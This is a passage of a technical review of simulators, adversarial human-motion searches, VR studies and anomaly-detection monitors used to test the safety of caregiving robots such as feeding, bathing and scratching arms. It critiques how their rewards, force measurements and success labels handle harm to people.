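The paper reports a 30.4% average increase in task success, but this figure is in percentage points because it is the average of the five differences. Average success rose from 52.8% to 83.2%, a relative increase of about 58%. Bathing and dressing account for most of the improvement.

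Some of the gain may come from comparing different robots. In bathing, for instance, the Sawyer earned the highest reward with the still person and the Jaco with the cooperative one. Scratching is the only task where the same robot, the Jaco, earned the highest reward with both.

The cooperative results are also a poor guide to care for people with severe paralysis. The simulated person had just enough strength to lift the arm and head against gravity, which many care recipients can't do. A policy trained only with a cooperative person may depend on that person's help, and later researchers have tested such policies with people who move in ways that were absent from training.

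The robots did worst at arm lifting. Each robot held a wide scoop that could have spread the weight of the arm, but the trained policies often lifted the arm with the scoop's thin edge, which put high pressure on the person and brought a large penalty. All four robots ended with a negative average reward, between −162 and −228, so pressing hard did not earn them a high reward. Despite the penalty, training failed to find a gentler way to lift the arm.

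For the other tasks, the paper reports rewards and success rates but no contact forces, so readers cannot tell how hard the spoon pressed against the lips in the 99 successful feeding episodes.

### Weaknesses as a safety test

Erickson and colleagues built Assistive Gym to train and compare policies. Judging whether a robot is safe is a more demanding use, and several of the simulator's design choices make it harder.

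The simulator handles safety mainly by subtracting points from the policy's reward, so a policy that gains 20 points by working faster and loses 15 by pressing too hard still scores higher overall. The Jaco averaged 281 points per episode when scratching a person who stayed still. Pressing on the itch with 30 N for a full second would lose it at most 15 points, about 5% of that total. However, the task reward for scratching also favours forces below 10 N near the target, which reduces the incentive to press too hard.

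Adding up penalties also hides brief, violent contact. A 200 N blow away from the target that lasts one step could break a tooth, and it adds 0.01 × 200 = 2 points to the penalty. Resting the tool on the person with 1 N for the whole 200-step episode is barely noticeable but adds the same amount (0.01 × 1 × 200). Anyone using the simulator to test safety should look at the highest force in each episode as well as the reward.

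Instead of a penalty, a designer can set a fixed limit that the policy cannot exceed to gain more reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Assisted Tasks* (Civit Bertran, 2020) tested such a limit in Assistive Gym's bathing task. The robot copied a demonstrated washing movement, and the programmed path kept the washcloth off a zone around the elbow, as a caregiver might avoid a sore spot. Erickson and colleagues also set a fixed limit, on the strength of the simulated robot's motors, to make high forces less likely. But a real robot may have stronger motors. If the person's arm blocks a commanded movement, the real robot could press harder than the simulated one did under the same policy.

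The simulator's handling of forced joints is a more serious gap. If a robot pushes a person's forearm up behind their back, the simulator returns the arm to its last possible pose as soon as the neural network classifies the new pose as impossible. The same thing happens if the robot pushes again. A real shoulder would resist, hurt and perhaps dislocate, but in the simulator the episode continues, and none of the seven penalties covers strain on a joint. A tester could get a useful warning by counting how often the simulator puts an arm back.

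The length of the time step also matters. The pendulum knocks in Han and colleagues' tests typically reached their peak force within about 40 milliseconds. If a knock lasted 80 milliseconds and the simulator took a force reading every 100 milliseconds, one knock in five would start and finish between readings. Other readings would fall well before or after the peak and understate the knock's force. Physics engines usually calculate in shorter steps than the policy uses, so the peak may well occur inside the simulation. To record it, the software has to store the highest force from all the shorter steps rather than the force at the end of each policy step.

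Assistive Gym's simulated people also have no skin or flesh. *RCareWorld* describes their bodies as simplified shapes that the simulator treats as rigid. Assistive Gym uses PyBullet's soft-material simulation for the hospital gown, but the arm inside the sleeve is still rigid. A washcloth can't sink into this arm and spread its load, and there is no skin to stretch, fold or tear. The peak force between two rigid objects depends heavily on the engine's contact settings, so comparing a force from this simulator with a pain threshold from a real forearm is risky. A monitor trained on these episodes will have the same gaps in its data.

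### Soft tissue and clinical data in RCareWorld

*RCareWorld* (2022) simulates six real care recipients, including a man with a brainstem stroke and a woman with cerebral palsy. It models each person using clinical measurements of their body, strength and movement, rather than modeling an average person.

Each care recipient has two sets of joint limits. Active range of motion is how far the person can move a joint unaided, and passive range is how far a caregiver can move it for them. Someone who cannot raise their arm at all may have a shoulder that a caregiver can move freely or one that has stiffened. To lift the arm safely, a robot has to stay within the passive range.

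Researchers can choose between two kinds of simulated body. In one, muscles pull on the skeleton. The force of a muscle's contracting part is F = a · F_max · f_L(L) · f_V(V), where a is the muscle's activation level and F_max is the most force it can produce. The functions f_L and f_V adjust the force for the muscle's length L and shortening speed V. F_max comes from a therapist's grading of the person's strength, which the paper describes as subjective.

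The other kind of body has soft tissue around the skeleton, modelled as a mesh of connected points between bone and skin. When a tool presses on the arm, the software shifts the points until they again satisfy rules about how the tissue may deform. The developers chose this method because finite element analysis, which engineers often use to calculate how materials deform, was too slow. Their version assumes that tissue responds equally in every direction, although real muscle does not because of its fibres. It calculates deformation and force, but not when skin bruises or tears.

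With the faster method, a skeleton alone ran at 507 frames per second on a laptop processor, a skeleton with muscles at 447, and one with soft tissue at 87. That is fast enough to watch in real time, but millions of training steps still take a long time.

The developers trained policies for six tasks. Bathing succeeded in 99% of episodes, dressing in 93%, feeding in 92% and repositioning an arm in 65%. Only the bathing reward includes a penalty for force. The reward for repositioning an arm depends only on the distance left to the target, so a policy is not penalized for dragging the arm there roughly. In this respect, the more realistic simulator's rewards take less account of safety than Assistive Gym's do.

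### Speed in Assistax

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) runs many simulated episodes at once on a graphics processor. To do this, it leaves out soft tissue entirely and models people, robots and furniture as rigid boxes, capsules and similar shapes. The tasks are scratching, toothbrushing, feeding, bathing and lifting an arm.

In the bathing task, Assistax ran about 40,000 steps per second against 97 for Assistive Gym, making it 412 times as fast. In the scratching task, it was 139 times as fast. Assistax was running 1,024 simulations at once on a graphics processor, while Assistive Gym ran one on an ordinary processor. Hinckeldey and colleagues estimate that the time for a whole training run falls from 8.3 hours to 20 minutes, a factor of about 25, and they call this comparison indicative.

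Some of the simulator's speed comes from turning off collisions between parts that are unlikely to touch. This is reasonable for training but a problem for safety testing, which is largely about unlikely contact. If a tester has turned off collisions between the robot's elbow and the person's face, the elbow passes through the face and the simulator records no contact.

Assistax improves on Assistive Gym by rewarding the robot for pressing with about 3 N while scratching and about 1 N while brushing teeth or placing a spoon at the mouth, instead of only penalising force above 10 N. It can also give each simulated person preferred ranges of force and speed and a dislike of repeated poking. The robot receives these preferences as part of its input.

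The reward still lets a robot trade these preferences against the task. In feeding, the task is worth up to 4,700 points per episode and the preferences up to another 1,880. A robot that fed the person perfectly while ignoring every preference could therefore earn 71% of the maximum, and in scratching it could earn 50%. The paper puts the preferences' share of the reward at 40 to 50%, which fits scratching but not feeding.

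Hinckeldey and colleagues also tested whether a robot can help people it has not trained with. They trained 630 simulated people for each task, with different preferences and disabilities, and then trained a robot with only five of them. To make the test hard, they picked the five who cared most about speed. The robot did markedly worse with the other 625, almost entirely because it did not respect their preferences, even though it received those preferences as input. The gap shrank when the robot trained with more people or with people chosen at random.

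This experiment would have taken far longer in a slower simulator. It suggests that a policy can finish a task with a new person while handling them in a way they dislike, so a success rate alone would not reveal the problem. All the results come from simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulator may sacrifice realism for speed.

### Scenes written by a language model

Researchers wrote the scenes in Assistive Gym by hand, and its random changes to them are small. For example, the robot's tool starts within 5 cm of the same place along each axis. *Generative Simulation for Policy Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the scenes. A user types a request such as "scratching an itch on the left arm", and the model (Gemini 3 Pro in the paper's experiments) writes descriptions of a person, a room and the robot's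 task.

The software then uses the description of the person to set the build and pose of a standard digital body. A separate program furnishes the room. If there is no suitable chair, a model that interprets images uses an overhead view of the room to propose a place for one. Finally, the language model writes code that positions the robot and plans the tool's path relative to the person's joints. The path may curve around obstacles on the way to the person but must follow straight lines near the skin.

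To check the planned movements, Wang and colleagues had the model write 20 motion programs for each task and ran them in simulation. They counted a program as a failure if it used the wrong kind of path near the person, if the tool lost contact for more than a tenth of the contact phase, or if another part of the robot touched the person. By these criteria, 90% of the scratching programs and 70% of the bathing programs succeeded. None of the criteria limits how hard the tool presses.

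The training data has the same gap. The researchers collected 4,000 demonstrations of each task, in 25 rooms and with 100 combinations of body and pose. They automatically discarded a demonstration if too little of the arm was visible or if the robot could not reach along the planned path, but not if the robot pressed too hard. Their simulator can surround the skeleton with soft tissue, but they used the rigid version to save time. The trained policies receive a depth camera's point cloud of the forearm, the gripper's position and the spot to treat, but no force reading.

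This approach trains the policy on a much wider variety of bodies, seats and camera angles than earlier simulators, which should make unfamiliar input less common, but it provides no training in how hard to press.

### Trials on real robots

Transferring a policy from a simulator to a real robot can fail even before a person is involved. In *Investigating Sim-to-Real Transfer and Multi-Agent Learning in Assistive Gym*, a thesis on Assistive Gym's drinking task, Schaffer found that the same commands produced quite different movements in the simulated and real PR2.

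Schaffer tried four kinds of command. When the command was a position for the cup, the simulated and real arms each calculated their own joint angles and could reach the same position with their elbows on different sides. Near a person's head, the real elbow could therefore hit the person's face even if this never happened in the simulator. Commanding changes to the cup's target position was worse, because small errors built up. Commanding exact joint angles worked better, but the simulated arm could move faster than the real one and got ahead of it. Commanding small changes to the current joint angles, as Assistive Gym also does, worked best.

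With these commands, the real PR2 carried a glass to an imaginary mouth in almost the same way as the simulated robot. The mouth was always in the same known position, and the test involved no person or camera, so the result applies to the robot's own movement and not to how it handles a person.

*RCareWorld* reports a trial with one real user, whose body measurements were similar to those of a simulated woman with a spinal cord injury. The user lay on a bed while a Kinova arm wiped coloured gel off their skin, moving from the shoulder to the elbow. Printed markers on the shoulder and elbow guided the robot. The developers had first retrained the policy for the forces this user found comfortable, up to 20 N, twice Assistive Gym's threshold.

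A trial succeeded if the robot reached the elbow without exceeding the comfortable force, and four of five trials (80%) did. The developers left out failures in which the camera misread the markers, although a wrong estimate of the arm's position is one of the main dangers in real washing. With so few trials, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

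Wang and colleagues tested their policies with five people, using a Stretch 3, a slim wheeled robot. Each person sat with their left arm on an armrest for four scratching trials and four bathing trials. In half of the trials, they slid the arm forward or back just before the tool arrived. The policies had been trained only with people who kept still.

| | Simulation | Real, arm still | Real, arm moved before contact |
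|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 96.3% | 100% | 80% |
| Bathing | 96.9% | 84% | 84% |

The movement made scratching less successful because the policy estimates how much of the scratch is done from the gripper's position relative to the arm. If the person moves their arm to the right as the tool is about to land on the right of the itch, the tool lands on the left instead, where the stroke should finish, so the policy treats the scratch as nearly complete.

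The success criteria again leave out force. A scratch counted as successful if the tool came within 10 mm of the target, even if it hovered just above the skin or dug into it. For bathing, the researchers stuck five adhesive strips along the arm and counted how many the robot removed or clearly shifted. It missed some because the towel passed over them without pressing hard enough. Without force input, the policy can't correct this or detect when it is pressing too hard. All five people could move their arm when asked, so they could probably also have pulled it away. Wang and colleagues propose adding simulated touch to the policy's input, which would give them a reason to train with the soft body.

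## Tests with people who move in unexpected ways

A robot that succeeds in 95% of episodes may still fail every time the person makes one particular movement, and the average does not show which movement that is. Researchers have looked for such movements by training a simulated person to make the robot fail, and by having real people enter the simulation with virtual-reality (VR) headsets and move as they like.

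### Training a simulated person to defeat the robot

Almost any policy fails if the person moves strangely enough, so a search for the worst possible movement tends to find flailing that care recipients would rarely do. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called RIGID that searches for ordinary-looking movements that make the robot fail.

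The method starts with a robot policy and the simulated person it learned to help. The researchers record 40 episodes of the two together, about ten minutes in all, as examples of natural movement. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second simulated person, the adversary, who tries to maximise

−R(π_R, π′) − λ · D(π′ ‖ π_H)

Here π_R is the robot's fixed policy, π′ is the adversary's way of moving, and π_H is the original person's. R is the robot's reward, and the adversary gains when it is low. D measures how much the adversary's movements differ from the original person's, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the adversary.

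D comes from another network, the discriminator, which is trained to output −1 for the original person's movements and +1 for the adversary's. D is the average of the discriminator's squared output on the adversary's movements. Its output and D both stay near 0 if it cannot tell the two apart, and D is 1 if it always can. The adversary and the discriminator train in alternation, so the adversary has to keep finding failures that look more ordinary.

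The invented numbers below show how λ changes the result. The robot's loss runs from 0 to 1, and the last three columns give the loss minus λ times D.

| Movement | Robot's loss | D | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing both arms | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.10 | −3.50 |
| Reaching forward, as if for a cup | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Holding the arm as in training | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

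The adversary scores highest by flailing when λ is 0.1 and by behaving like the original person when λ is 5. Reaching for a cup, the movement a safety tester most needs to know about, scores highest only at values in between.

### Reading the curve

He and colleagues train adversaries with many values of λ and plot each one as a point. The horizontal axis is naturalness, the share of the adversary's movements that the discriminator classifies as the original person's. The vertical axis is how badly the robot did, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The natural-adversarial curve is the line through the outermost points. For each adversary on the curve, they found no other that was both more natural and worse for the robot.

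A robust policy has a curve that starts high on the left, where people move bizarrely, and drops steeply as their movements become more natural. If the curve stays high further to the right, ordinary-looking movements also make the robot fail. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and lower is better, unlike AUROC for a monitor. A small area doesn't rule out a dangerous movement, because a narrow spike adds little to it, so He and colleagues advise looking at the whole curve.

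Each curve requires 54 separately trained adversaries and 648 hours of processor-core time, or 27 days on a single core. The researchers choose the values of λ in three rounds, and each round after the first concentrates on the range where naturalness jumped most in earlier rounds.

### Failures in the scratching task

He and colleagues tested RIGID only on Assistive Gym's scratching task, which they simplified by limiting the itch to two places, the middle of the forearm and the middle of the upper arm. They compared four ways of training the robot.

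| Training | Area under the curve | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning with one simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Training with three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns to infer what kind of person it is helping | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard training, then practice with adversaries from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

The standard policy had perfect task success, but the search found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. The failures the paper illustrates include the robot hitting the person's head. Training with three people slightly reduced the area, where smaller is better, but made the robot worse at its ordinary task. The paper describes the existing robust methods as an improvement on standard training, but PALM's area is larger than the standard policy's.

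Training with the adversaries worked best. The researchers picked the adversaries that did the most damage at naturalness scores from 0.2 to 0.8, and had the robot train with them 15% of the time. The area fell by a quarter and task success stayed at 100%. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because two standard policies that differed only in their random starting point produced different curves, and the table has one figure per method with no measure of spread.

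A low reward is also a poor measure of danger. If the person moves their arm out of reach, the robot gets a low reward but hurts nobody. The researchers asked five people to watch pairs of episodes that were about equally natural but differed in how well the robot did. The viewers rated how well the robot scratched and how much danger it caused, and the researchers subtracted the scratching rating from the danger rating. A harmless robot that never reaches the itch therefore gets a higher "danger" score than a harmless one that scratches well, so the score can't be used to tell failure from harm.

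To check whether the search had missed any failures, He and colleagues had eight newcomers act as the person in VR, and then one of the researchers tried to make the robot fail. None of their episodes fell outside the curve, so the search had found failures at least as bad at every level of naturalness. The researcher could easily break one policy by extending an arm, which sent the robot into an unstable spin. However, when the team repeated the search with a different mathematical measure of naturalness, they found some failures that the first search had missed, so the curve is only a lower bound on how badly the robot can do.

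### Natural for whom?

"Natural" here means similar to 40 recordings of a simulated person who learned to move by collecting reward together with the robot. No human movement went into the training. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that recordings of real people could replace the simulated ones. They also argue that care tasks usually have a standard way of cooperating, such as holding out an arm to be dressed, with some variation between people.

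They also asked 15 people to compare adversaries with VR users who had similar naturalness scores and judge which movement looked closer to the simulated reference. The viewers saw little difference. This supports using the discriminator to measure similarity to that reference, but it doesn't show whether the reference itself moves like a person.

The reply about standard ways of cooperating is weakest for the people who most need care. A spasm is natural for someone with a spinal cord injury, but it is not a small variation on holding out an arm. The discriminator would give it a low score, so a tester who looked only at the natural end of the curve would ignore it. The discriminator also has no memory, so it can accept a series of ordinary poses in an implausible order.

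More recent work has put human movement into the training. Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, trained a simulated person for two tasks, in which a robot either helps the person stand up or lifts and carries them. A discriminator trained on motion-capture recordings of six real people scores pairs of successive poses, so it can pick up some unnatural changes of speed. A second reward encourages the simulated person to vary how it does each task.

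The researchers then measured how closely the movements resembled the recordings, with higher scores meaning more realistic movement. The full method scored 0.384 for standing up. A simulated person trained without the recordings scored 0.003 and took up contorted postures that earned reward. Standing up is a different task from scratching, but the result gives good reason to doubt that a simulated person trained on reward alone moves naturally.

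Ban and colleagues' simulated person cooperates with the robot, so this work addresses only half of the objection. The method does not rule out an adversary that must satisfy the same discriminator, but the recordings would have to include people with tremor, spasticity or weakness. Otherwise, the search would again treat their movements as unnatural.

Recordings of real people are not enough for these tests, because a recorded person does not react to the robot. *Learning to Assist* (2026), which trains simulated helpers and recipients together, found that playback failed for this reason in close physical assistance. In a safety test, a played-back arm would keep following its path even with a spoon in the way.

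Most people's behavior falls somewhere between perfect cooperation and trying to make the robot fail. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024) covers some of this range by testing feeding and bathing policies with a simulated person whose reward differs from the robot's. An adversarial search for feeding would also need a more realistic mouth than Assistive Gym has. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* describes one that could work, a soft head with a moving jaw that lets the simulator calculate contact between spoon and mouth.

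### Real people in a virtual wheelchair

*Assistive VR Gym* (2020) lets a real person control the simulated person's movements with a headset and two hand controllers. The software moves the virtual head and hands to match and calculates the angles of the waist, shoulders and elbows. Eight people without disabilities, aged 19 to 24, each did 16 trials of 20 seconds. They sat in a real wheelchair for feeding, drinking and scratching, and lay on a real bed for bathing. Each person tried two versions of the policy on both the PR2 and Jaco robots.

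The original policies were trained with simulated people who held still. The table gives their success rates in simulation and with the eight participants, then those of the revised policies.

| Task | PR2, simulated | PR2, VR, original | PR2, VR, revised | Jaco, simulated | Jaco, VR, original | Jaco, VR, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
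| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

In simulation, the two robots performed equally well. With real people, the Jaco's average fell to 16% while the PR2's rose slightly, probably because participants could lean towards the spoon or cup. In some of the stranger failures, the PR2 backed away from a person waiting to be washed, and the Jaco moved its arm behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the person.

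In pilot tests, the researchers noticed that real people differed in height and bent at the waist, whereas the simulated people never bent and all those of the same sex had the same torso. A slouching person was therefore outside the training distribution even before moving, and sudden movement was not the main cause of the original policies' problems. For the revised policies, the researchers varied torso height over a range of 20 cm and tilted each of the three waist joints by up to 10° in either direction, but the simulated people still did not move during an episode.

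The revised policies scored about the same as the original ones in simulation, so a developer without VR would have seen no reason to prefer them. With real people, the Jaco improved at drinking and scratching but got worse at feeding. The PR2's gain came entirely from scratching. Neither robot wiped off the 30% of markers required for a successful bath, although their average rewards improved.

These rates are rough. If each of eight people either succeeds or fails, every rate should be a multiple of 12.5%, but 42% and 45% are not. Participants rated the revised policies significantly higher for success, comfort and safety, but they had practised each task with a revised policy beforehand, which may have taught them how to cooperate with it.

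Newer simulators still do not fully account for movement at the waist. In Assistax, the simulated person can move either the head or the right shoulder and elbow, depending on the task, but never the waist. Hinckeldey and colleagues, who developed Assistax, acknowledge that their trained partners do not capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

### What a headset leaves out

Participants in *Assistive VR Gym* felt no contact from the robot. If the virtual spoon pressed into their gums, the simulator could calculate a force, but they felt no pain and so did not flinch, tense a muscle or clamp down on the spoon. The study can test how a robot approaches someone, but it provides little evidence about what happens after the robot touches them. Participants agreed that they would be safe with a real robot, but they based this only on what they saw.

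Touch seems to change how people behave in VR. In *Feel the Presence*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to a virtual street robot that asks for help. Twelve people wore gloves that pressed on their skin and resisted their fingers, and 24 people from an earlier study had used ordinary hand controllers. Both groups helped the robot in at least about 96% of trials. But glove users also patted it, nudged it with their feet and dragged it by its flagpole, while controller users patted it only once. Six controller users had trouble judging distance, compared with one glove user.

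Some of this difference came from having free hands. Five glove users said so, and only one credited the feeling of touch. The gloves also cover the wrong part of the body for caregiving, since a feeding robot touches the mouth and a bathing robot touches the arm. The finding still matters for VR tests of caregiving robots, because people holding controllers may move less freely than they would in real life.

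*Assistive VR Gym* also had no participants with disabilities. The researchers asked participants to complete the task and left uncooperative movement to later work.

### The gap when people really move

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPHRI*, trained a scratching policy on simulated people who kept still, then tested it on 12 real people aged 18 to 35. The robot made three passes along the forearm, which had five markers as targets. In half of the scratching trials, the person moved their arm once, as far as they liked, during the second pass.

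| | Arm still | Arm moved once |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reached in simulation | 92% | 92% |
| Targets touched on real people | 79% | 63% |

Moving the arm lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points in the real-world test but did not change the average in simulation. This is probably partly because the simulated arm moved only 2 to 3 cm and a target counted as reached if the tool came within 2 cm of it, whereas the real tool had to make contact. A robot that slightly missed the moved arm could pass the simulated test and fail the real one. Wang and colleagues suggest training with more realistic human movement or adjusting the policy on real data.

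Realistic movement in simulation may not be enough. Ban and colleagues' policy helped simulated people stand up in 95.7% of episodes, but when they tested it on a real robot with a manikin, the robot's arms did not reliably rise high enough. They retrained the policy with more than six minutes of real demonstrations before letting the robot help one person without disabilities.

### Test cases for a monitor

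A monitor needs to be tested on both bad and normal episodes, and adversarial search is a better source of bad ones than the *Assistive VR Gym* study. Once trained, an adversary can generate any number of episodes at no risk to anyone. The study contains about 43 minutes of interaction in total, and in many of its failures the robot never reached the person, which is a task failure rather than an unsafe deviation.

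VR is more useful for the normal episodes, because real people slouch, fidget and lean in ways that a simulated person may not. VR can also help estimate how common a problem is, which a search designed to find failures can't. With eight participants, that estimate is very rough. If none of them has a certain problem, up to about 31% of similar people could still have it, at the 95% confidence level.

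Mixing the two sources carelessly would make a monitor look better than it is. If every bad episode comes from an adversary and every normal one from a cooperative person, a monitor can score well by recognising the adversary's odd movements. It might then raise an alarm whenever a user has a tremor, and fail to raise one when the robot drives a spoon towards the cheek of someone sitting still.

A fairer test could use pairs of episodes like those from He and colleagues, in which the two episodes differ by less than 0.1 in naturalness but by more than 0.3 in how badly the robot did. If the tester also checks the contact forces to confirm that exactly one episode in each pair is dangerous, a monitor can tell the two apart only by responding to what the robot is doing to the person.

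## Monitors tested on simulated failures

Tytarenko trained diffusion policies for a simulated Jaco arm on four Assistive Gym tasks (feeding, bed bathing, scratching and lifting a person's dangling arm), then compared six monitors on the episodes these policies produced. The results cover failures caused by the policies' own mistakes, not by an adversary.

### The policy-stopping problem

Tytarenko defines the policy-stopping problem as deciding, while an episode is still running, whether to stop the policy immediately. In ordinary anomaly detection, a factory engineer can train a monitor on a machine's normal runs and use it on later runs of the same machine. In the policy-stopping problem, the monitor is trained on a demonstrator's recordings but has to evaluate a different policy, which was trained on those same recordings.

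A trained policy may move the robot quite differently from the demonstrations it learned from, even when both do the task well. The feeding demonstrations came from a person steering the arm with a keyboard, which tends to produce short, separate movements. A policy trained on them might deliver the same spoonful in one smooth curve. The monitor should allow that curve even though it is new to the monitor, but should stop an equally unfamiliar movement that ends with the food on the person's chest.

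A developer could avoid this problem by recording the policy itself and labelling its failures. With a real caregiving robot, that would mean letting an unmonitored policy fail near people, which is a good reason to start from demonstrations alone.

*Learning When to Stop* treats a similar problem mathematically. Its learner may stop when it cannot act reliably. A good learner rarely stops in the setting where it trained, and in a new setting it does little worse than the expert before it stops. The method requires recordings of the same expert in the new setting, but they need not include the expert's actions. For a feeding robot, that could mean recording the original demonstrator again with each new care recipient.

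### Disagreement among five predictors

Tytarenko trained five networks on the same demonstrations to predict the simulation's next state from its current state and the robot's movement. Each network began from a different random starting point. Their predictions are close together in familiar situations but spread out in unfamiliar ones, where the training data does little to constrain them.

For each quantity l in the state, such as the height of the spoon, the monitor measures the spread as

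Uˡ = √(Σᵢ (fᵢˡ − f̄ˡ)²) / (K − 1)

where fᵢ is the prediction of network i, f̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of networks. It then adds up the spreads of all the quantities. Suppose the five networks predict spoon heights of 30, 30, 31, 29 and 30 cm. The spread is about 0.35. If they predict 22, 35, 30, 41 and 27 cm, it is about 3.7, ten times as large.

Tytarenko tested two versions of the monitor. One scores each step separately and keeps the highest score so far. The other uses all the data since the start of the episode, which may help it detect a spoon that drifts slightly further off course at every step.

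Disagreement among the five networks measures how unfamiliar a situation is, so a monitor that relies on it can miss dangers that appear in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations include hard presses on the arm, all five networks may agree about what happens when the robot presses hard.

### Reconstruction error and likelihood

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress a recording into a short code and rebuild the recording from it. Tytarenko used a variational autoencoder, which also keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. The network was trained only on demonstrations, so it should rebuild similar episodes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor's score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original recording and the rebuilt one.

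A normalizing flow estimates how probable a recording is. It is a reversible network f that turns each recording x into a set of numbers z = f(x), and training adjusts f until the demonstrations, once transformed, follow a bell curve. The probability of a new recording is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the data around x. The anomaly score is −log p(x), so improbable recordings score high.

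As a simplified example, suppose a flow takes only the tool's speed x as input, the usual speed is about 30 cm per second, and the flow has learned z = (x − 30)/2. A speed of 31 gives z = 0.5 and a score of 1.7, while a speed of 40 gives z = 5 and a score of 14.1. A diffusion policy gives no usable probability for its own plans, but a separate flow can give one for the resulting movements.

Tytarenko also tested Tran-AD, an existing anomaly detector that reads 20 steps at a time and keeps the highest score from any window.

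### Scoring an unfinished episode

MVT-Flow, the flow that Tytarenko adapted, scores complete robot recordings. If it is given only the first two seconds of a successful spoonful, it may rate the recording as improbable just because the rest is missing.

Tytarenko's first change was masking. Each time the network trains on a demonstration, the software picks a random length between 1 and 200 steps and blanks out everything after that point. The network therefore trains on the beginnings of demonstrations as well as on whole ones.

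Masking creates another difficulty, because a bad episode often begins like a good one. A network that treats every normal beginning as fully normal will be just as confident about the start of a bad episode. Tytarenko therefore gave short recordings less weight in training:

w = max(√((K − K_min)/(K_max − K_min)), w₀)

Here K is the number of time steps given to the network, K_min is 1, K_max is 200 and w₀ is 0.1. This K is unrelated to the number of predictors. A recording cut at 20 steps has a weight of 0.31, one cut at 100 steps has 0.71, and a complete one has 1. The adapted flow learns most from complete episodes and stays less certain about their beginnings.

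### Results at each stage of an episode

The table gives the adapted flow's FPR@TPR95, its false positive rate when it catches 95% of bad episodes. The times assume Assistive Gym's usual 20-second limit.

| Task | 10% (2 s) | 30% (6 s) | 50% (10 s) | 75% (15 s) | 100% (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Arm lifting | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
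| Bed bathing | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Scratching | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

With its threshold set to catch 95% of bad episodes, the monitor would interrupt most good attempts at every task two seconds into an episode. Halfway through, it would still interrupt about a fifth of good spoonfuls, half of good baths and almost two-thirds of good scratches. AUROC at the halfway point gives a more favorable picture (0.94 for feeding, 0.81 for bathing and 0.79 for scratching) because it averages over thresholds that catch far fewer of the bad episodes.

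The early scores are still better than guessing. For arm lifting, AUROC is already 0.88 after two seconds, surprisingly high given that the robot has barely begun. The monitor may be detecting starting positions from which the policy usually fails. That would be useful, since the robot could ask for help before moving, but it is different from detecting a dangerous movement.

Halfway through the episode, the adapted flow had the lowest FPR@TPR95 on every task, tied with the original flow on arm lifting. Earlier, no method was consistently best. After two seconds, the five predictors that read the whole episode so far did best on feeding (0.51), and Tran-AD, usually the weakest method, did best on scratching (0.72).

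Tytarenko concludes that the adapted flow consistently outperforms the original. This is true for AUROC, where the adapted version never scored lower in 24 comparisons and sometimes scored much higher. After two seconds of bathing, it scored 0.72, while the original scored 0.40, worse than guessing. But by FPR@TPR95, the original did better in three comparisons, including feeding at 20% of the episode, where its false positive rate was 0.37 and the adapted version's was 0.61. Tytarenko does not report the number of test episodes or how much the results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

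In one illustrated feeding episode, the score stays low until the arm drops the food and spins unusually, then it spikes and the system halts the robot. The halt came too late to prevent the spill, but Tytarenko explains that without it the arm would have twisted dangerously and might have damaged itself.

### Failed tasks and harmed people

Tytarenko labels each episode only as a task success or failure. A bath that bruises the arm can therefore count as a success, while one in which the washcloth only hovers above the arm counts as a failure. As a result, a monitor can score perfectly without detecting any dangerous presses, and one that reacted only to dangerous presses would score poorly.

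A tester could also label each episode by its highest contact force. Comparing a monitor's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on the failure labels would show roughly how well a monitor that detects failures also detects harm.

The labels also do not record when an episode went wrong. If the robot loses control of the spoon at 12 seconds, no monitor can detect this at 2 seconds, but the early columns of the table still count it as a missed failure. A low early score can therefore mean that the monitor is slow or that nothing has gone wrong yet.

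A monitor is most valuable during bathing, because the person's arm may be numb, but this task had the least reliable demonstrations. The program that supplied them often failed at bathing, and Tytarenko suggests that its recordings may cover too few situations. If failed demonstrations stayed in the training data, the monitors also learned to treat some kinds of failure as normal.

### Episode length as a clue

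The high scores at the end of the episode may not reflect an ability to recognise danger. Tytarenko notes that failed episodes run to the maximum length, while most normal ones finish within 50 to 75% of it. At the last cut, a program that only counted steps could separate the two groups almost perfectly. Such a program would be useless as a safety monitor because it would raise the alarm only after the robot had been failing for some time.

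The bathing results make this explanation plausible.

| Detector, bed bathing | FPR@TPR95 at 50% | at 75% | at 100% | AUROC at 75% | at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five predictors, one step at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Five predictors, whole episode so far | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Original flow | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
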